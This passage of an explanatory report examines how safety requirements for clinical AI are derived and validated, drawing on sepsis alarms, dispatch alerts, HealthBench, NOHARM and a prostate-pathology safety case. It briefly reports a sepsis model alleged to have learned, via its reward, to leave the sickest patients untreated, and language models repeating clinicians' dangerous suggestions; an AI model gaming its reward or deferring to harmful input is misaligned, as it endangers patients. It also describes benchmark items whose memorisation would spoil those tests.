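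The model had learned from other hospitals' patients, but that may not fully explain its poor performance at this one. Wong and colleagues also found that the area under the curve rose to 0.80 if they counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun. By then staff have often ordered tests and drugs, and a model's scores can reflect their suspicion through the record. More generally, a developer's performance figure may not measure what a ward needs, which is a warning before anyone has noticed the problem.

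Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it, so the 2021 results shouldn't be used to describe what hospitals run now. But a better figure for a newer version would need the same scrutiny, starting with whether the test counted only warnings that came before staff acted.

A hospital buying any sepsis alarm could draw on this case to write a requirement such as: "On this hospital's own patients, the model shall flag at least 60% of sepsis cases before staff order antibiotics or blood cultures, with no more than five flagged stays for each case." Clinicians would have to set the two numbers, and the hospital could then test the model against them by running it for some months without showing anyone its alerts.

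The dosing adviser needs a different requirement. The 67% doesn't apply to it because it doesn't detect sepsis, even though the disease, users and setting are so similar. But results from elsewhere still deserve suspicion. The adviser's developers trained it on American records, so a British hospital should repeat the counts of unsafe doses for its own patients before relying on the original counts.

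### Copenhagen: alerts that changed little

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and each minute's delay to defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. Call-centre staff miss around a quarter of the arrests that happen outside hospital. A Danish model that analyses emergency calls did better than staff on old recordings. Blomberg and colleagues then tested it on live calls in Copenhagen, in a randomised trial published in 2021.

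The model flagged 5,242 calls, of which 654 were cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random.

| | Confirmed arrests | Recognised by dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| With alerts | 318 | 296 (93.1%) |
| Without alerts | 336 | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't show that alerts are useless. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight worsening to an improvement of nearly 7 points.

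In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) used the result to justify a different kind of study at the Welsh Ambulance Service. They noted that the trial had measured whether dispatchers improved but had not investigated why they didn't. They suggested that the model may have raised so many false alarms that dispatchers lost confidence in it, or that the dispatchers may already have been too good to improve much.

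Each explanation leads to a different requirement. If false alarms were the problem, the requirement should limit them. Seven out of eight flagged calls were not confirmed arrests, which fits this explanation. The trial's figures also give some support to a version of the other explanation. Dispatchers without alerts recognised only 77.5% of arrests across a wider set of calls that included ones the model did not flag, but they did much better on the calls it flagged. Apparently the model and the dispatchers tended to find the same arrests easy, so the alerts usually added little to what dispatchers already knew. A sensible requirement would then be: "In recordings of arrests that dispatchers missed, the model shall flag at least half within the first minute." High accuracy across all calls would not be enough to pass.

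The Welsh team did not choose between the explanations. They planned to interview 15 to 20 staff, from call handlers to risk managers, build a clinical safety case from a hazard analysis, and test the system in a simulated call centre. The test would measure how long people took to recognise an arrest and to act on it, and how heavy the work felt. The requirement therefore applies to the dispatcher and the model together. The team also identified a hazard that could not have been found in Copenhagen. Few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so the developers might have too few recordings to train the model on, and they would have to show that it could handle such calls. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* is a protocol with no results, and two of its authors work for the Danish company that makes the software.

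The dosing adviser can fail in the same way. A good recommendation may match the dose the doctor already intended, or the doctor may dismiss it along with the bad ones. The adviser's safety case should therefore compare the doses patients receive with and without it, as Sivaraman and colleagues did in their experiment with American physicians.

### Hindsight and the last accident

After an accident, the warning signs look obvious because everyone knows which ones mattered. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the accident. On her previous lap, the safety driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. An engineer can guard against hindsight by asking what people could have known beforehand. Uber still deserves criticism by that standard, because its own training already prepared drivers for pedestrians crossing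 mid-block. Hindsight is a stronger objection to the estimate that an attentive driver had two to four seconds to react, since the investigators knew where and when to look.

Learning from accidents can also leave a team prepared only for a repeat of the last one. The city of Tempe had a decorative brick path on the central reservation that looked like a place to cross, and replaced it with rocks that are hard to walk on. The change was cheap and may have helped, but only at that spot. AECL likewise fixed the Therac-25's software faults one by one as they were discovered. Leveson and Turner argue that this did not make the machine safe, because complex software always has another bug.

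Uber's earlier record would also have been a poor guide. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, 25 times from behind. A team that drew its requirements from that list would have worried about rear-end collisions and might well have made its cars brake more gently, which would have made things worse for Herzberg. Requirements based on the most common past failures may be the opposite of those needed to prevent a rare, fatal one.

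### False analogies and new kinds of failure

The lesson about emergency braking shows how an analogy can mislead. A car is usually safe once it stops, so "when in doubt, stop" is a reasonable rule, and the Therac-25 could also switch off its beam without hurting anyone. But suddenly stopping a vasopressor pump is hazardous. The two older cases support giving the pump an independent safeguard, but they don't show what it should do.

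Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, borrowed from road vehicles more carefully. They adapted the car industry's levels of automation to infusion pumps and used the analogy to decide what to ask. To answer those questions, they analysed the pump's tasks with a consultant anaesthetist, a nurse and a pharmacist, and interviewed ten more clinicians.

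Some failures have no precedent to learn from. Nobody who studied the Therac-25 would have predicted that a self-driving car could discard a pedestrian's past positions because it had reclassified her. Sujan and colleagues cite critics who thought a sepsis model had learned to leave the sickest patients untreated because its reward favored doing so. The model's developers disputed this, but an ordinary infusion pump could not fail this way at all, because it does not learn. To find failures like these, a team has to rely on guidewords, people who know how learned models fail, and testing.

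### The case that general causes recur

Nancy Leveson answers these objections by arguing that the details of accidents change far more than their causes. In *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), she revisited the causes she had identified in 1993 and found most of them still common in medical devices, aircraft and other industries: too much confidence in software, the removal of hardware backups, reuse of old code on the assumption that it must be safe by now, and blaming operators for design flaws. She also writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. She bases this on 30 years of investigating accidents and reading reports, but gives no count.

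At least one recurring cause of failure, complacency about automation, has independent support. NTSB investigators cite research that found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation, and they had seen it themselves in the grounding of a passenger ship. Sujan and colleagues add a driving study in which people came to rely on an autonomous car within a week and spent most of their time reading or on their phones, although the researchers had trained them on its limits. They also cite research on mammograms, where wrong output from a computer made radiologists worse at some difficult cases. Because complacency appears in so many kinds of work, a team building a dosing adviser should assume that doctors will become complacent about it too, unless tests show otherwise.

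This reply is convincing about people and organisations, which change slowly, but less so about the technology itself. In *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective*, Sujan (2023) expects the safety problems of AI in healthcare to be "some old, and some novel", which seems right. Past failures are a good source of requirements for supervision, independent safeguards and local testing, but a much poorer one for what happens inside a learned model.

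### Whether reading about failures helps

There seems to be no study comparing the requirements written by engineers who were given reports of past failures with those written by engineers who were not. Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton say that researchers still need to work out even how to measure learning from incidents.

The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. The US Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after it lost the *Thresher* in 1963. Leveson reports that the Navy had previously lost a submarine every three years on average, and that none in the programme had been lost in the 54 years since. At the old rate, it would have lost about 18. Submarines also changed in many other ways, so the whole improvement can't be credited to the programme. The programme also did much more than study one accident. It accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and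 tests, and does not allow estimates of the probability of future failures.

Neither of the two hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied listed omitted antibiotic doses, the problem that staff at their own hospitals had reported most often. A brief check of the incident reports would have revealed it.

Reading about failures could also narrow people's thinking, much as Siddique fears a machine's draft analysis would. A team that has just studied the Tempe crash may write six requirements about inattentive supervisors and none about mislabelled blood samples.

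An experiment could measure both effects. Researchers could ask 40 small teams to write requirements for the same dosing adviser and give a randomly chosen half of them a folder of past failures. Independent clinicians would then compare the requirements with a hidden list of hazards, half of which have a parallel in the folder. If the teams with the folder covered more of the hazards that have a parallel but fewer of the others, teams should list hazards on their own before they open it. That order adds almost no work, so there is little reason to wait for the experiment before adopting it.

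## Requirements for language models written by clinicians

A tester can compare a dose with a limit or count the cancers a model misses, but neither method works well for a language model that answers in free text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to take for a bad headache. A good answer could recommend paracetamol in many different wordings. The same answer would be dangerous if the person had mentioned a stiff neck and a fever two messages earlier. No single number measures how far such an answer is from safe, and often it is dangerous because of what it leaves out.

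Clinicians therefore describe what a good answer to a particular case would contain. The work usually goes like this:

1. Choose cases, either real ones or invented ones that resemble them.
2. Write criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care now".
3. Weight the criteria, so that a missed emergency counts for more than a clumsy phrase.
4. Grade the model's answers, usually with a second language model because there are too many for people to read.
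5. Measure how often clinicians agree with each other and with the automated grader.
6. Use the results to train the model or to decide whether to release it.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria, while a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

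Here is an invented example, in which a user reports that their father's speech has been slurred for 20 minutes:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that this could be a stroke | +6 | Met | Met |
| Asks exactly when the symptoms began | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Advises against giving food or drink | +5 | Met | Not met |
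| Uses plain language | +4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 20/30 = 67% | 20/30 = 67% |

The two answers receive the same score, although only B gets the father to hospital. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese test, calls this scoring "compensatory" because good points make up for bad ones, and uses a threshold instead. A safety requirement should go further and fail any answer that does not say to call an ambulance, whatever else it contains.

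One part of HealthBench comes closer to that. HealthBench Consensus uses 34 criteria for critical behaviour, such as emergency referrals, that several physicians validated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for it and three other versions:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
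| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' own tasks) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores are corrected for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

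Scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly and then nearly stopped improving. In 2025, OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3. GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 without the length correction, slightly below o3, but this does not show that the newer model gives worse medical advice. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between strong models reflect quirks of grading more than quality, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

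The Consensus score has also plateaued, which matters more for safety. The missing 4.5 points could reflect dangerous answers or good answers that the grader marked wrongly, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A few clinicians could tell them apart by reading the failed answers.

Averages also hide how much a model's answers vary. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance. A patient usually sees only one answer, which may be much worse than the average.

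### Whether physicians agree on the grades

OpenAI published physicians' individual grades, so outsiders could study them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of the consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians grading at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). This gives a rough kappa of (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On criteria about emergency referrals, the physicians disagreed 25.8% of the time, slightly more than average.

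Strict and lenient physicians were not the main problem. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing information mattered more:

| Type of conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

To reduce disagreement, a team can add the missing facts to a case before anyone grades it, unless the case is meant to test whether the model asks for them. The gain may be modest, since this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nearly all cases had just two graders, so when graders disagreed, there was usually no majority to follow. The methods for combining experts' judgements described earlier would help, but few companies could afford a structured discussion of thousands of answers.

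Physicians can also agree on a criterion that is wrong. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for its weights and no formal link to medical evidence. *Position* (2026) checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional against clinical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881, did not mention 67, and contradicted 28. The other nine concerned questions on which the guidelines acknowledged a lack of consensus or evidence. The check relied on a language model with some manual verification, so the paper lowers its estimate of supported criteria from 89% to 86%.

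The 28 contradictions need a clinician's attention because each could teach a model something harmful. Some may be correct, though, if the guideline is old or comes from another country. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes such disputes easier to settle by linking each medical criterion to a record of the source passage, its version, the patients it covers, and any threshold and unit. When a guideline changes, a reviewer can find every criterion that depends on it.

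### NOHARM and the harm of leaving something out

HealthBench's points measure general quality. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, set out to measure harm, and have since expanded the work. They drew 100 cases across ten specialties from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect the patients and made ten variations of each case.

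In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose with protective drugs, a slower infusion and close monitoring. Gemini's answer is fluent and sounds careful, so a doctor in a hurry might accept it.

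To build the scoring scheme, the team asked eight language models for good and bad actions in each case, and physicians reduced the suggestions to 4,249. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Error if the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out causes severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | No harm recorded |
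| 3, 2, 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it causes mild, moderate or severe harm |

A moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. Suppose a case has one vital action, two moderately important ones and four minor ones. A model that recommends everything except the vital action covers six of the seven actions (86%) but earns only 20 of the 44 weighted points (45%).

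The weights make the score much more sensitive to danger, but they don't measure how much worse one harm is than another. Wu and colleagues chose them because they produced a stable ranking of models. Like the 30-point penalty for the AI Clinician, the weights were partly a technical choice, even though they look like a judgement about patients.

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate actions, but this figure is also less reassuring than it sounds because ratings within two points of each other counted as agreement. Three physicians who thought an omission would cause mild, moderate and severe harm would therefore count as agreeing. The team partly made up for this by counting a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. That rule prevents one pessimistic physician from inflating the results, but someone writing a safety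 requirement might prefer to discuss every action that even one specialist considered critical.

Among the 24 systems in the main analysis, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice. Clinical tools that search medical literature before answering did best as a group. These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not how often patients were actually injured.

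Eight language models generated the actions, so the scoring scheme may lack an important step that none of them generated, and no model would then lose points for omitting it. Asking the specialists to write their own lists of actions first would have reduced this risk.

### Physicians working with a model

Wu and colleagues also tested how doctors performed with and without AI. They gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a chat window with GPT-5.4, and any tool they liked. All 606 written plans were scored with the same scheme.

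Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below many of the models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and those who used a chat sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice, because the physicians and the model missed different things.

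Part of the gap may come from how doctors write. The automated grader often counts an action as omitted if the plan only implies it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who writes "start the new tablet" may intend to see the patient again in a month. But the instructions asked for complete plans, and intending to arrange a follow-up doesn't protect the patient if the doctor then forgets.

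A hospital could use the result to write a requirement for what the screen shows rather than for the model: "Before a doctor closes a consultation, the system shall list any action it rated critical that is missing from the plan." A tester could then repeat the experiment and count how many critical omissions remain. The list would have to be short, or doctors would soon dismiss it as they do other alerts.

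### Invented and omitted statements in clinical notes

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Clinicians can grade the note against the transcript, which is a firmer standard than opinion. They can check each sentence of the note for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the transcript), then check the transcript for anything important that the note omits. They can grade an error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

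Suppose clinicians check 300 notes of 30 sentences each and find 90 invented sentences, 30 of them major and each in a different note. Only 1% of the sentences are invented, but one note in ten contains a major invention. Omissions may be harder to catch, because a doctor who reads the draft has a fair chance of noticing an invented symptom but has to remember the conversation to notice a missing one.

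A requirement should therefore measure errors per note and apply to the version on sale: "In 300 consultations from this clinic, no more than 3 notes shall contain a major invention, and no more than 6 a major omission." The clinic's doctors would have to choose these limits, perhaps after checking how often their own handwritten notes leave something out.

### Conversations about mental health

No transcript or laboratory result shows what a chatbot should write to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Each did at least one of four tasks: writing ideal answers, analysing the model's answers, rating their safety, or advising on the general approach. The number who rated answers may therefore be much smaller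 than 170.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, and outside experts reviewed them. For example, the model should respond with empathy without confirming a delusion, and should encourage contact with other people. Trainers used the guides to teach the model, and graders used them to test it.

| Subject | Experts found fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o | Answers that automated graders judged compliant, earlier GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate of the fall in non-compliant answers in real use |
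|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

All three measures point to a real improvement, but they are hard to combine. The automated results imply that non-compliant answers fell by 94% for emotional reliance and 61% for suicide, whereas the experts found more improvement in the answers about suicide. But the experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated graders compared it with an earlier GPT-5, so the difference could come from the graders or from the models. If clinicians had rated the same two models as the automated graders, OpenAI could have checked whether the automated graders were too generous.

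The experts' percentages also omit the starting rate. A fall of 52% could mean that undesired answers went from 40% to 19%, or from 4% to 2%. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so neither rate would apply to ordinary use, but a safety case needs to state how many undesired answers remain.

Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the ratings. Psychiatrists often differ over when to urge someone to contact a crisis line and when to keep listening, so some disagreement is reasonable. A rule that every answer must satisfy every clinician would therefore be impossible to meet, but a simple majority could overrule the one specialist who recognised a dangerous answer. A team could instead require a majority for tone and wording, and have a second panel review any answer that even one clinician calls dangerous.

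OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It did not publish a minimum score for release. Without one, the tests can show whether models are improving but not whether any of them is safe enough.

### The company's experts and the company's grader

OpenAI chooses the physicians, decides what counts as desired behaviour, trains the model and publishes the results. It also has a strong interest in those results being good. OpenAI has reported that a California court combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding.

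HealthBench is public, and Borgohain and Mariathas could do their study because OpenAI released its physicians' disagreements as well as its scores. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's published health scores after finding a configuration error. These are good safeguards for HealthBench, but OpenAI uses the mental-health tests internally, so outsiders can't repeat them.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers. It also reports that a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than answers physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that physicians scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, while ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Physicians can still judge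 answers that are better than their own, but they are less likely to notice when an answer leaves out something they would not have thought to include.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, to grade answers, which raises a separate problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other, in roughly 55% to 75% of cases for both. This shows that the grader is no noisier than a physician, but it could still have a consistent bias, such as a preference for answers written in the style of OpenAI's own models, which would not average out over thousands of answers.

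Wu and colleagues tested for that bias by changing the grader, and OpenAI's models still did best among general-purpose models when Claude and Gemini graded. Their main grader also agreed with physicians slightly more closely (kappa 0.80) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.78). Checking whether a plan includes a blood test is probably easier than judging whether an answer expresses the right amount of doubt, and this difference favours criteria that name a specific action.

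Publishing a test creates a risk that developers will train models on the answers. Wu and colleagues keep 70% of their cases private. When they had two models memorise the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern.

### Harm that builds over many messages

Testing single answers also doesn't show how a model responds when the user pushes back or supplies a bad idea. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 difficult published cases along with the reasoning of a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis. Expert clinicians had graded the harmful suggestions in this reasoning by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that could have killed the patient. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5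 repeated 25.9% and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%.

Running each case 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%. This safeguard costs little, but a hospital would have to check that it doesn't also remove rare but correct advice.

With mental health, the danger may lie in the conversation as a whole. Each reply to a lonely user can be kind and sensible while the user gradually stops seeing friends. OpenAI has responded with newer tests that simulate long conversations with a difficult user and judge every reply, not just the last. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

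The score for these tests is the share of replies that comply with policy, which makes long conversations look safer than they are. If 98% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only 36% of 50-reply conversations would have no unsafe replies (0.98⁵⁰). Failures probably cluster, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, a requirement should limit the share of conversations with any unsafe reply.

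The second response addresses warning signs spread over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use later. Mental-health experts advised on when to create them and how long the model should consider them. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

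The notes can be wrong (they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy), and a false note about suicide could affect how the model treats someone who is well. They also cover only self-harm and harm to others. The work did not examine emotional reliance, which is likely to develop over weeks or months.

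## Checking and revising requirements before and after deployment

A chatbot could pass every test about suicide and violence and still harm people who come to depend on it, if nobody wrote a requirement about dependence. Engineers therefore check both whether the model meets its requirements (verification) and whether meeting them would keep people safe (validation).

The requirement described earlier allows the pedestrian detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 video frames. Suppose testers pool the frames for five pedestrians, each in view for the same time. A detector that detected four of them in every frame and never detected the fifth would miss 1 frame in 5. It would pass verification, and the car could hit the fifth person. The fault is in the requirement, which should apply the limit to each pedestrian separately.

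### Expert review and simulation

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to validate requirements. In a review, domain experts read all the documentation and judge whether the requirements would make the system safe. In a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the requirements, run it through a set of scenarios and watch what happens.

A simulation is most informative if the program standing in for the model behaves as badly as the requirements allow. For the sepsis adviser, engineers could write a short program that swings the vasopressor dose between 0.04 and 0.786 every four hours, which is just within the limit on dose changes. If the simulated patient's blood pressure collapsed, the limit would be too loose, even if the real model behaved well. But the result depends on how realistic the simulated patient is and on whether someone thinks of the right scenarios.

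Reviews also depend on who takes part. AMLAS requires verification to be "sufficiently independent" of development, and suggests separate teams or organisations for the most critical models. It sets no such condition for validation, so a doctor who helped write the requirements may also approve them. That doctor might well spot a wrong number, but is unlikely to notice a hazard they never thought of. The five people in the sepsis workshop included no nurse and dropped the guideword "early", and they would probably have approved their own list.

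The NHS supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, does not close this gap. Its list of points where clinicians can help omits validating the requirements, though it describes the list as "not prescriptive".

A second group would probably find failures that the first missed. When the two hospital teams analysed the same antibiotics, only about a third of the failures they identified were on both lists. If a hospital can't spare a second group, one outside clinician could list hazards before reading the team's list.

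Verification can also lead developers to revise a requirement. If they can't build a model that meets its requirements, AMLAS tells them to return to the data, the requirements or both. A model that fails more often in bright sunlight may only need more images taken in those conditions. Changing the requirements is riskier, because the easiest way to pass verification is to loosen them. People who did not build the model should therefore validate any loosened requirement before the developers use it.

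### An approved cancer tool in an Oxford hospital

A product approved by a regulator still needs a second check, because the regulator cannot examine every hospital that will use it. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an approved product as an Oxford hospital introduced it. Jia also led the sepsis workshop study.

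The product, Paige Prostate Suite, helps pathologists examine slides of prostate tissue. One module marks a digitised slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it shows a "focus", the single point most likely to be cancer, and a tissue map that highlights all suspicious areas. Another module measures the tumour and gives it a Gleason score, the sum of two numbers for the patterns in the tissue. Scores normally run from 6, the least aggressive, to 10.

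The FDA had approved only the detection module, for use as a check after the pathologist's own reading. British and European approvals covered both modules and let pathologists use the detection module during their reading, as the Oxford hospital did. The results stay hidden until the pathologist clicks an "AI button".

A team with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds applied the SHARD guidewords to the clinical workflow and found eight hazards. The team's worst severity rating, "significant", means death or permanent harm.

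| | Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Risk | Compared with Paige's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Tool marks a cancerous slide as clear | Low | Significant | Moderate | Extra control, same risk |
| H2 | Tool marks a benign slide as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate | Extra control, same risk |
| H3 | Slide is cancerous, but the focus is on benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor | Extra control, lower risk |
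| H4 | Tissue map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| H5 | Tissue map covers the tumour and benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More precise definition |
| H6 | Tissue map highlights only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| H7 | Gleason score is discrepant with the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More precise definition |
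| H8 | Output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

The team and the pathology department's IT manager then traced the data's route between the hospital's computers and Paige's. They identified three possible technical failures: the tool fails to receive, analyse or display a slide; results come back late; or slide images do not match the patient. The team listed these as causes, separate from the clinical hazards, because a software failure doesn't always endanger a patient. For example, if the tool fails completely, the pathologist can report without it. The separation also let the IT manager and the pathologists each work on the part they knew.

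The mismatch shows how a sensible local rule can create a danger. The hospital did not want Paige's system to have direct access to patients' identities, so its software removes them before sending a slide and links the results to the patient afterwards. This linking could attach a result to the wrong person. The hospital's IT specialists responded with "contextual launch", which gives each patient a unique link to the results. The other two hospital trusts in the project connected the same model differently, so their risks of a mismatch could differ. One, for example, exported its images to the cloud every day.

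### What the second analysis changed

Paige's hazard log had one general entry for false measurement or grading of cancer. The hospital analysis split it into four more specific hazards, H4 to H7. Three of these concern the tissue map, which the American version lacked. H7 arises because the hospital uses the detection and grading modules together.

The tissue map is also a control, so the team lowered the risk rating for H3. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous, then changed the answer to benign after seeing the focus on benign tissue. With the map, the pathologist can see the other suspicious areas. The team left the ratings for H1 and H2 unchanged because it judged that contextual launch only offset the extra risk from removing identities.

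The comparison by Jia and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that they found new hazards nobody could have identified during development. The clearest local discovery is how identities could get mixed up. H4 to H7 are finer versions of a hazard Paige had already listed, and Paige could have analysed the tissue map while designing it. The finer definitions are still useful because a tester can count maps that leave out part of a tumour more easily than cases of "false quantification".

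### Why a grade is "discrepant"

For one patient, the tool gave a Gleason score of 8 (4+4), while the pathologist gave 7 (3+4) because most of the glands were well formed. The team called such scores "discrepant" instead of "wrong" because pathologists often disagree about borderline cases, and more than one score may be reasonable. Another reason was that the model learned from human grades and has no better standard than those.

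A requirement that the tool "grade correctly" would have no clear test, but a hospital can count discrepancies between the tool and the pathologist. This count misses cases where both make the same mistake. Pathologists in the project met to discuss selected cases, and adding a random sample of cases where the tool and the pathologist agreed could expose some of these shared mistakes.

The choice of measure needs validation too. Developers often report weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more heavily. It gives the same weight to confusing patterns 3 and 4 as to confusing 4 and 5, although the first confusion may do more harm. A tool could therefore reach the required kappa even if most of its errors were of the more harmful kind. Jia and colleagues recommend choosing measures that reflect clinical harm and explaining the choice in the safety case.

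### Ratings that need another opinion

The team concluded that none of the eight risks required further controls. For H7, that conclusion depends on the judgement that its severity is "moderate". If the severity were "significant", the risk would become "major", and the team's rules would require action.

Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the lower severity. One is that the tool grades only slides it has already marked as suspicious, but this affects how often a discrepant grade occurs, not how much harm it does. The other is that doctors also consider blood tests and the cancer's stage before choosing a treatment. That is reasonable, but Jia and colleagues also accept that a wrong score could lead to too much or too little treatment. A urologist from another hospital would be a good reviewer for this rating.

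The rating for H3 assumes that pathologists keep searching the rest of the slide. The team acknowledges that it would have to raise the severity if pathologists became less vigilant.

The team also saw some of the hazards in practice. In one patient, the tool marked a benign slide as suspicious. In another, the focus was on benign tissue, while the map marked the real tumour, 0.6 millimetres long, along with some benign areas. All the patients described had cancer in other samples or a tumour the tool had correctly detected, so these cases don't show what happens when a patient's only tumour is on a slide the tool marks as clear.

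The team estimated the likelihoods from experience because it had no counts. The safety case also leaves the evidence for all five of its lowest-level claims to be added later, so it is closer to a plan for an argument than a finished argument. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige, which is another reason to want an independent review.

### What two companies made of AMLAS

Laher and colleagues came closest to a healthcare trial of AMLAS when they held workshops with the mammogram company and the company that predicts unplanned care. The lead researcher, from NHS Digital, asked each company how its existing practice compared with AMLAS's six stages. Neither company built a safety case with the method.

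| Stage | What the companies already did | Gaps and difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Considered how the model's output affects care | AMLAS did not state clearly where clinicians should take part |
| 2. Requirements | Set targets for performance and robustness | They did not derive the targets from system safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Kept some data out of training | They set no safety requirements for the data |
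| 4. Learning | Trained, tested and weighed trade-offs | They kept no development log for safety purposes |
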